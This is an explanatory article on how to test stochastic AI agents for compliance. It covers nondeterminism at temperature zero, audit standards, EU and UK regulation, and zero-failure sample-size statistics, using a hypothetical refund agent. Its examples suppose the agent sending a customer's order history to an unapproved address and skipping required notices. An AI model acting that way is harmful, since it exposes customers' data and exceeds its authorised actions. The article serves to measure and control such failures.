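# Applying Deterministic Compliance Checks to Stochastic AI Agents

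## Compliance checks, AI agents and why their behaviour varies

A compliance check tests whether an organisation meets a requirement set by law, by contract or by its own management. Organisations meet these requirements through controls, which are measures that an auditor or regulator can test, such as a spending limit, a second signature or an automatic block on certain payments. To check ordinary software, a tester supplies an input, compares the software's behaviour with the requirement, and usually records either a pass or a fail. One result can hold for many later runs, because ordinary software normally does the same thing when the input and stored data are the same.

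AI agents weaken that inference. An agent consists of a language model, its instructions, the tools it acts through and the software that runs it. The model produces text. The software, which engineers call a harness, reads some of that text as commands, carries them out (looking up an order, say, or sending an email) and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its model and the logic that connects them, and counts the model's version and settings as part of the model. On that definition, changing any of these four produces a different agent, even if the product keeps its name.

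Agents are also stochastic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions by chance. Bhardwaj argues that this undermines the software testing habits of checking that an output equals an expected value and of deciding whether a test passes from a single run, since a single failure or success may be due to chance.

### A refund agent and three rules

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles a million refund cases a year. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and can issue a refund, send an email, pass the case to a person or close it. It has three rules to keep:

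- Rule A caps the refunds that one customer can receive in a day.
- Rule B forbids sending personal data to recipients whom the retailer has not approved.
- Rule C requires the agent to give the customer a notice of complaint rights before it closes a case.

A run is one complete attempt at one case, and a trial is a run made for a test. A scenario is the test situation, which consists of the task, its inputs, and the state of the databases and the clock. The violation rate is the probability that a run breaks a given rule, for a stated mix of scenarios.

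Much of the checking can still be deterministic. To check Rule A, a program can add up the refunds in the log after a run and compare the total with the cap, and it will always return the same answer for the same log. Rule C is almost as easy to check if the notice has a standard text. If the agent words the notice itself, a judge (a person or another model) has to decide whether the wording satisfies the rule, and the judge's decisions can vary too. Even a perfect check of Rule A tests only the run that produced the log.

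An agent can finish a case and still break the rules. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish completing a task from completing it with authorised actions only, and they count a permitted handover to a person as a safe ending. For example, an agent that pays the right refund but copies an outsider into the confirmation email has finished the case and broken Rule B.

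### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a support agent has four possible next actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

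| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this agent denies the request outright in about 2% of runs. An unusual draw often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which returns different information and affects every later step.

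The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. The same seed, model, input and arithmetic produce the same tokens, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hosted models have offered less repeatability. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes outputs for a fixed seed as only "mostly" identical, and notes that changes to OpenAI's serving setup, perhaps a few times a year, can alter them. A user in a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI now marks the parameter as deprecated.

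Several current models do not let callers set the temperature to zero, which is the obvious remedy for varying behaviour. Anthropic tells callers to omit the temperature setting on Claude Fable 5.2, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only value the earlier model accepts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which a retailer might well pick for a million routine cases, can return an error when code sets a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

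### Different answers at temperature zero

Where temperature zero is available, the software normally takes the highest-scoring token at every step instead of drawing one at random. The output still varies between runs, even though this method should produce the same output every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports how much the output of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, varied when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each run generated 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

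Rounding makes this possible. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. How busy the server is therefore affects the last digits of the scores, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens. Variation is also commonly attributed to the many cores of a graphics chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same batch of requests gives identical results each time.

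The lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations that depend on this order (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order stays the same at every batch size. All 1,000 completions then matched, but the fix slowed processing. In a separate timing test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix.

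Later measurements support the near-tie explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and every change fell among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest. Even such rare changes add up over a long answer. When a fine-tuned small model answered mathematics questions, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. They also found that repeatability can be accidental. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on the gap between the two leading scores at any batch size they tried, but with 384 tokens it shifted that gap at more than half of the steps for batches of 8 and 16. A team that tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that it had no problem. *Understanding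 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can also alter responses, especially those of reasoning models.

As of late 2026, two widely used open-source programs for serving models offer the fix as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, still in beta, that makes a model's output independent of the other requests in the batch. It lists the chips and models supported and warns that the mode may slow the server down. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar mode, off by default, in which repeating a request with the same seed produces the same response, even above temperature zero. Whoever operates the server controls these settings, so a retailer that hosts its own model can use them, but one that rents a model through a provider's interface depends on what the provider exposes.

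Temperature zero can also make an agent worse at its job. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Its score at zero still varied between 18.2% and 21.4% across passes through the tasks.

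### Wording, tools and model changes

Repeatable inference produces the same output for exactly the same input, but customers seldom word the same request identically. One writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service, including refunds, and reran each task with five paraphrases of its instructions. Sensitivity to the paraphrases varied widely between models. Many handled outright tool failures better than reworded instructions, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

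They also ran each task five times with identical instructions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, but only 0.36 when four out of five succeed. Scores were low across the models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The order may hardly matter for Rule A, but it is all that Rule C requires, because a notice that arrives after the case has closed is a violation.

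Tool results vary for reasons outside the model. The order database may change, a new daily cap may begin at midnight, or a payment service may time out. Timeouts are a particular problem for Rule A. Conventional software makes a repeated payment request harmless by attaching a key that lets the payment service recognise the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh when it retries, so the new request may differ from the first and fail to match a key derived from it. The retailer could then pay twice.

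Finally, the model itself can change. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without notice. Using a fixed model name gives limited protection, because the name may be an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Providers also announce some changes that users cannot avoid, as when Anthropic set 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent needs new tests after either kind of change, because the old trials were run with a different model.

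### Variation between runs and between scenarios

These sources produce two sorts of variation that a compliance test has to keep apart. An agent may act differently when it repeats one scenario, and it may do well in some scenarios and badly in others. Let qₛ be the probability that a run of scenario s breaks the rule, and wₛ the share of real cases that look like s. The violation rate is then the weighted average p = Σ wₛqₛ, and the variance of a single pass/fail result splits exactly in two:

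p(1 − p) = Σ wₛqₛ(1 − qₛ) + Σ wₛ(qₛ − p)²

The left-hand sum measures variation between runs of one scenario, and the right-hand sum measures variation between scenarios.

Real agents' results vary both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. On a second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the coding tasks in a single attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would solve about 88% at least once and only about 0.5% all five times. The estimates fall well between these extremes.

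This difference affects how likely a test is to catch the refund agent's violations. Suppose two versions of the agent each violate Rule B at a rate of 1%. The first breaks the rule with a probability of 1% in every scenario, while the second always breaks it in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. If a tester picks one scenario at random and runs it 100 times, the chance of catching a violation is 63% for the first version and 1% for the second. If the tester instead picks 100 different scenarios at random and runs each once, the chance is 63% for both. The rate of rare harmful actions is also much harder to estimate when failures are concentrated on a few inputs.

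### Why repeatability is not compliance

A fully repeatable agent behaves like the second version. Suppose the retailer hosts its own model, switches on the deterministic mode, fixes the seed and freezes the tool results. Every qₛ is then either 0 or 1. If a customer writes, "Please copy my accountant on your reply," and the agent sends the full order history to an unapproved address, it will do so every time that message is repeated. If no test scenario contains such a request, the test suite will pass on every run, with identical logs.

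Fixing the seed does not remove the underlying failure rate. It determines the outcome for each exact input, but a million customers send a million different inputs, and some of those will still produce failures. Repeatability does help with diagnosis, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for regression tests and for replaying an incident, where an engineer needs to know whether a change in the prompt or the code caused a change in behaviour.

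Many organisations would first check an agent by running it once to see whether it keeps the rule. If the test cases are drawn from the same mix as the real ones, an agent that breaks Rule C in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of passing. Over a million cases a year, it would then omit the notice or send it too late about 10,000 times, or 27 times a day. If the cases are independent, chance would move the yearly total by only about 200 in either direction. An agent that breaks the rule in 30% of runs would still pass a single-run check 70% of the time. If the 1% agent does fail, a team that reruns the check has a 99% chance of getting a pass.

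## What auditors and regulators ask of a control

An agent that breaks Rule C in 1% of cases may or may not be compliant, depending on the form of the requirement. Compliance can mean that an outcome never occurs, that a process operates as designed, or that measured performance reaches a threshold. The retailer could write its refund cap in any of these forms, and each needs its own evidence.

| Demand | Rule A in this form | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
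|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome must never occur | No customer ever receives more than the daily cap | A block that makes the excess payment impossible, plus a check of every payment | One payment over the cap |
| A process must operate as designed | The retailer checks each refund against the cap before paying | A review of the design, plus a sample of refunds showing that the check ran | A gap in the design, or too many refunds that skipped the check |
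| Performance must reach a threshold | Fewer than 1 case in 10,000 exceeds the cap | Enough trials on a realistic mix of cases | A measured rate clearly above the limit |

### Outcomes that must never occur

Liability under US sanctions law depends on the outcome. The Treasury can fine a company for paying a sanctioned person even if the company did not know who the recipient was, and a long record of lawful payments does not undo the violation. Evidence of a good compliance programme can reduce the fine but does not remove liability.

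Rule B is a ban of this kind, since one email sending a customer's order history to an unapproved address breaks it. Trials may catch an agent breaking such a rule, but passing them doesn't prove that it never will. An agent that breaks Rule B once in a million cases would do so about once a year at this retailer, yet have a 99% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a violation. The system's design can provide stronger evidence. If the email tool rejects every address outside an approved list, the model cannot use it to email an outsider, whatever text it produces, as long as the list is correct and the tool works.

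### Processes that must operate as designed

Financial auditors mostly examine processes. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2201*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard, when they audit internal control over financial reporting. If the retailer is listed, Rule A could be part of such an audit, because refunds reduce revenue. Rules B and C fall mainly under privacy and consumer law.

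The auditor tests a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it, and its operation, meaning whether it ran as designed and whether the person running it had the authority and competence to do so. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance, and a control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation" to be effective. The cap check on refunds might therefore still be effective if a few refunds skipped it, whereas a single payment over the cap would violate a ban.

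A process requirement can also be stricter than a ban. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. A year without a refund above the cap may only mean that no customer asked for one, so the auditor has to test the check itself, perhaps by submitting such a refund to see whether the system stops it. The severity of a weakness likewise depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large that error could be, not on whether one has happened yet.

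The standard also ranks tests by how much evidence they usually give. Inquiry, which means asking the people involved, gives the least and is never enough on its own. Observation gives more, inspection of documents more still, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, gives the most. If an auditor asked the refund agent whether it stays within the cap, the reply would be no stronger evidence than inquiry gives.

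### Performance that must reach a threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements of this form for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because a provider that chose them after seeing the results could pass almost any system. The Act thus allows a high-risk system to be wrong sometimes, but it specifies no acceptable error rate and leaves the provider to set one before testing.

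Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and high-risk systems must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On a natural reading, this means the level of performance must stay consistent, so an agent whose violation rate stayed at an acceptable 0.1% could satisfy this requirement even if it answered the same question differently on different days. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under the article, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, and backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve it.

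A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers areas such as employment, credit and essential services. For systems that are high-risk, the 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. Providers of high-risk systems therefore need to check for later amendments before planning around the original dates.

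The delay to the standards matters because the Act is so general. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without a standard, the provider has to defend its own choice of metric and threshold.

### Why auditors test software lightly and sample people

Suppose a supervisor has to approve every refund above £200. To test this control, an auditor picks a random sample of those refunds from across the year, checks each one for the approval and counts any missing approval as a deviation. The auditor has already set a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the control would still be worth relying on. The auditor bases the sample size on that rate and on how much risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptable.

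The PCAOB standard sets no sample sizes. Audit firms commonly test about 25 or more instances of a control that people perform many times a day. They commonly test an automated control only once for each type of transaction it handles, which auditors call a "test of one". A sample of 25 is meant to catch controls that fail often. If a supervisor misses 1% of approvals, there is a 78% chance that a sample of 25 will include none of the misses.

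Automated controls can get even lighter treatment after the first year. The PCAOB standard calls this benchmarking, and justifies it on the ground that fully automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns caused by human failure. The auditor tests the control once and treats the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor may rely on the baseline without repeating the test, on two conditions:

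- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

The auditor has to set a new baseline from time to time. Even ordinary software can fail without a change to its code, and the standard gives two examples. A program that calculates interest depends on its table of rates, so an error in the table makes the calculation wrong. A control written for a file of positive amounts stops working when someone starts posting negative amounts (credits) to it.

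A short program that enforces Rule A would suit benchmarking well. It adds the proposed refund to the customer's earlier refunds that day and rejects it if the total exceeds the cap. An auditor can identify the program, see from its compilation date that nobody has changed it, and look up the stored cap.

Now suppose that only a sentence in the agent's instructions enforces Rule A. The agent may obey it in one run and not in the next, so a test of one is weak evidence of its violation rate. Verifying that nothing has changed is also hard, because the retailer can prove that its instructions are the same as last year's, but the provider may have updated the agent's model.

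A retailer that rents a model also cannot assume the model will stay the same just because the retailer is unable to alter it, since the provider still can. This weakens the case for benchmarking the model as purchased software. Under the PCAOB standard, purchased packages are especially good candidates for benchmarking when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers alter the source code.

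Hosting a fixed model in a deterministic mode would solve part of the problem, because the auditor could confirm that the model's files hadn't changed since last year. But nobody can list every type of customer message the way an auditor lists "refund below the cap" and "refund above the cap", so the auditor would still need a sample to learn how the agent handles messages outside the baseline test.

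### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting, finance and audit associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its guidance is not law, but US rules require management at listed companies to assess the company's controls against a recognised framework, and the PCAOB standard gives COSO's as an example.

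COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies that framework to generative models. The first basic characteristic it lists is that "GenAI is probabilistic, not deterministic", so it says companies should treat a model's output as a claim that needs checking. It contrasts these models with the rule-based software robots covered in COSO's earlier guidance on automation. It also advises companies to consider whether a task needs generative AI at all, since conventional software is sometimes more reliable. Conventional software is clearly more reliable for checking the refund cap, which takes a sum and a comparison.

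How much evidence a company needs depends on what COSO calls reliance. In its example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries using only the system's output, the company is relying on the AI. If the person responsible for the control repeats the matching, for all the items or a sample, and documents the review, it is not. Where a company relies on AI for a control over financial reporting, COSO expects it to:

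- document the prompt, the configuration and the model version;
- give a clear rationale for its sampling and resolve the exceptions it finds;
- keep enough evidence to support the design and operation of the control.

COSO treats agents as one of eight types of AI use, under the heading of workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution. For this type, it recommends simulating changes before they go live, requiring more than one person to approve them, and documenting the expected route of each task so that people can detect deviations. In a related example, an agent posts accounting matches automatically only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception, and it sends all others to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a fresh sample afterwards. The refund agent could work the same way, paying routine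 refunds itself and passing doubtful ones to staff, but the retailer would first have to show that the agent's confidence scores separate right decisions from wrong ones.

One of COSO's illustrative cases shows why the test population matters. A legal team used a model to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The model was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so testing it only on clean PDFs would have overstated its accuracy on the faxes. Later, a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse, and the team returned to the earlier version within 24 hours.

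COSO also suggests that organisations may have to redefine control failure. It expects them to move from a single indicator, such as pass or fail, to tolerance ranges for several measures, including accuracy, bias and data leakage. It does not say how wide the ranges should be, how many cases to sample or what confidence level to require. A tolerance for data leakage conflicts with Rule B, which allows no unapproved disclosure. The retailer could use a tolerance to decide when to investigate or shut down the agent, but staying within it would not make a disclosure lawful.

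### Whether an agent is an automated or a human control

COSO's test of reliance helps determine whether the agent is a control. If a separate program blocks refunds over the cap, that program is the control, and the agent only proposes transactions, as a clerk would. The auditor can benchmark the program and does not need to assess whether the agent obeys Rule A. The agent becomes the control when the retailer relies on it to apply a rule, which might be the case for Rule C if no other software checks for the notice before the case closes.

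The PCAOB standard lists factors that raise or lower the risk of a control, and on most of them an agent is closer to a human than to an automated control. Automated controls generally carry lower risk if the general computer controls are effective, but risk rises with a control's complexity and the judgment it involves. An agent exercises judgment when it decides whether a reworded notice still explains the customer's rights. Changes in the key people who operate a control also affect its risk, and a model update is similar to replacing the whole customer-service team at once.

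The comparison does not hold for scale. Fifty clerks will make varied mistakes, and colleagues may notice some of them, but an agent that misreads one kind of request can repeat the mistake in every conversation where that request appears. However, an agent is much easier to test than a clerk. The retailer can run it through 10,000 invented cases before it serves any customers, and can give it the same awkward complaint 500 times.

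When an agent acts as a control, the auditor should therefore sample its decisions, as with people, and the company should record and approve every change to its model, instructions and tools, as with software. The auditor should also start a new sample after each material change.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance on agents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), regulated firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and which controls they need to manage the risks in real time and under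 stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the system.

*AI Agent Governance*, from the compliance site Policy Authority, quotes the guidance as requiring senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and oversee the models in their area. This requirement concerns the manager's conduct, so whether an agent makes a mistake does not by itself determine whether the manager has met it.

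Some of the guidance concerns a ban on acting without authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that a company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. It may need authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Albu lists credit broking among the activities that may need authorisation, so a retailer whose agent began arranging loans for purchases would have to check whether it was allowed to do so before assessing how well the agent did it.

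The guidance also refers to the Consumer Duty, existing FCA rules that require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give consumers the information they need. If a firm's own tests show that an agent omits an important notice in 1% of cases, the firm will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

Neither Albu nor Stan reports a numerical limit on failures or a requirement that an agent act identically each time. That fits the FCA's description of its approach to AI as based on principles and outcomes. The FCA says it plans no extra AI regulations. Instead, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and the UK regulators for competition, data protection and communications,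 also starts from existing law and describes how it applies to personal AI agents.

### Where determinism is required and where it is assumed

None of these regimes requires an agent to be deterministic. The AI Act provides for probabilistic thresholds, COSO assumes that generative models are probabilistic, and the FCA holds firms responsible for what their agents do. Even a ban, such as the one in sanctions law, requires only that the prohibited outcome never occur. A stochastic agent can comply if a reliable control blocks prohibited payments. Determinism alone doesn't ensure compliance, because a deterministic agent might pay the same sanctioned customer every time.

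Some shortcuts in testing rely on determinism. Benchmarking is the clearest case, but under the PCAOB standard a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, can also be enough evidence that some lower-risk controls operate effectively. An agent may handle the same transaction differently the next time, so a walkthrough shows only one of its possible results. A retailer that cannot use these shortcuts has to do more testing, but it can still receive a clean audit opinion.

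Re-performance is the strongest kind of test in the standard, but rerunning an agent on a refund case does not show whether its original decision was right, even if it acts the same way again. The auditor can instead re-perform the deterministic part by adding up the refunds in the original run's log and comparing the total with the cap. Rerunning the agent many times is still useful for estimating how often it breaks the rule.

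## How many trials justify a pass

The number of trials an agent needs depends on the violation rate the retailer wants to rule out. Suppose the retailer decides the agent may break Rule C in at most 1% of cases. It draws test scenarios at random from the same mix as its real cases, runs each one once, and records whether the notice went out before the case closed. If the trials are independent, each has the same probability p of a violation, regardless of the other results, where p is the agent's violation rate. Trials that share a template or a fault are not independent and provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

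### The zero-violation pass rule

The simplest pass rule is to run n trials and pass the agent only if all of them are clean. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above the limit, a clean result produces a false pass. A retailer that accepts a false-pass risk of at most 5% therefore sets p at the limit and chooses n so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

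Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Agents with rates further above the limit are less likely to produce n clean trials, so 5% is the worst case. The last column below gives the number of violations an agent exactly at the limit would commit in a million cases.

| Limit on the violation rate | Clean trials needed | Violations a year at the limit |
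|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. Changing the confidence level matters much less. For a 1% limit, 90% confidence takes 230 clean trials and 99% takes 459.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to eight public test suites that people cite as evidence of a model's safety. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit. The largest has 2,100, so none can support a limit of 0.1%. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance of a perfect score.

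The tester has to fix n in advance, because stopping at a favourable moment or retesting after a failure raises the false-pass risk.

### The rule of three

The same equation can be solved for p once the trials are over. After n clean trials, the highest violation rate that the tester cannot exclude at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this bound for small drug studies in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. In their example, initial doses of a cancer drug could cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and doctors want to know whether an added treatment reduces that rate. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can conclude at 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless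 because a small study found no harm.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the agent's violation rate could still be about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

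The rule of three is a poor approximation with fewer trials, but the conclusion is much the same. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises the practice of giving an agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean trials leave a failure rate of up to 25.9% possible (the rule of three gives 30%). Auditors commonly take a sample of 25 when they test a frequent human control, and a clean sample of that size would leave rates of up to 11.3% possible.

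### Exact bounds when some trials fail

If x of the n trials break the rule, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the violation rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would have a probability of only 5%. It is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With x = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the equation behind the zero-violation rule. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not an approximation to it. For 1,000 trials it gives:

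| Violations in 1,000 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |

With one violation, the observed rate corresponds to 1,000 violations a year at this retailer, and the upper bound to about 4,700. The tester passes the agent if the upper bound is no higher than the limit. Bhardwaj proves that basing the verdict on a Clopper–Pearson bound keeps the false-pass risk below the chosen level, though his scheme can also return an inconclusive verdict.

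Many statistical packages report a two-sided interval by default, which puts a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Its upper end for 299 clean trials is 1.23%, so a tester who used it would fail an agent that passes under the one-sided rule. The test plan should state whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how the pass rule performs over many uses. If testers apply the 299-trial rule to many agents with violation rates above 1%, at most about 5% of those agents will pass. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the similar belief that a published 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

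Training does not reliably prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, meant them as a guide to action that would be right at a known rate in the long run, not as a statement about any single case.

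The chance that a bad agent passes can be very different from the chance that a passing agent is bad. Suppose the retailer tests 100 candidate agents, of which 10 have a violation rate of 0.1% and 90 have a rate just over 1%. About seven of the good agents and four or five of the bad ones will pass the 299-trial test. More than a third of the passes are then false, even though each bad agent had at most a 5% chance of passing. If 90 of the candidates were good and 10 bad, fewer than 1% of the passes would be false.

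To estimate how likely a particular agent is to fail, the tester needs a prior distribution, which states how plausible each violation rate was before the test. *Scan the Skill* gives a simple example in which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand. After ten clean actions, the probability that the agent fails its next one is then 1/12, or 8.3%. This prediction is about a third of the 25.9% upper bound because the bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence.

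Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should put what they know into the prior. When no events have occurred, priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. They also warn that a 95% bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone reuses it in a later calculation. A retailer would make this error if it hired staff to deal with 10,000 missing notices a year because 299 clean trials could not exclude a rate of 1%. Drug regulators' guidance has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, which can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

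The 95% confidence level also accounts only for chance variation. If the test cases are easier than real ones, or the judge accepts notices that don't explain the customer's rights, the true violation rate may be well above the bound.

### Good agents that fail the test

An agent with a violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has about a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation (0.999²⁹⁹), so it fails the test about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent needs a violation rate of about 0.017%, or about 1/58 of the limit.

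Manufacturers have long dealt with this problem in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects a sample from a large batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch bad enough to reject, which corresponds to the risk of a false pass. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch good enough to accept.

An operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, shows both. It plots the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate, for a plan that tests n items and accepts the batch if at most c are defective:

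P(accept) = Σᵢ₌₀ᶜ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan that tests 52 items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The plan accepts 99.8% of batches with 1% defective items, 73.9% of those with 5%, and 22.3% of those with 10%. An inspector told only that a batch had passed could easily assume the test was stricter than this.

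To reduce the risk of failing a good agent without increasing the risk of a false pass, the tester has to run more trials and allow some violations. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, allowing one violation raises the required number of trials from 299 to 473. The table compares the OC curves of three pass rules for that limit.

| True violation rate | 299 trials, none allowed | 473 trials, one allowed | 773 trials, three allowed |
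|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% | 75.6% | 92.9% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 46.0% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

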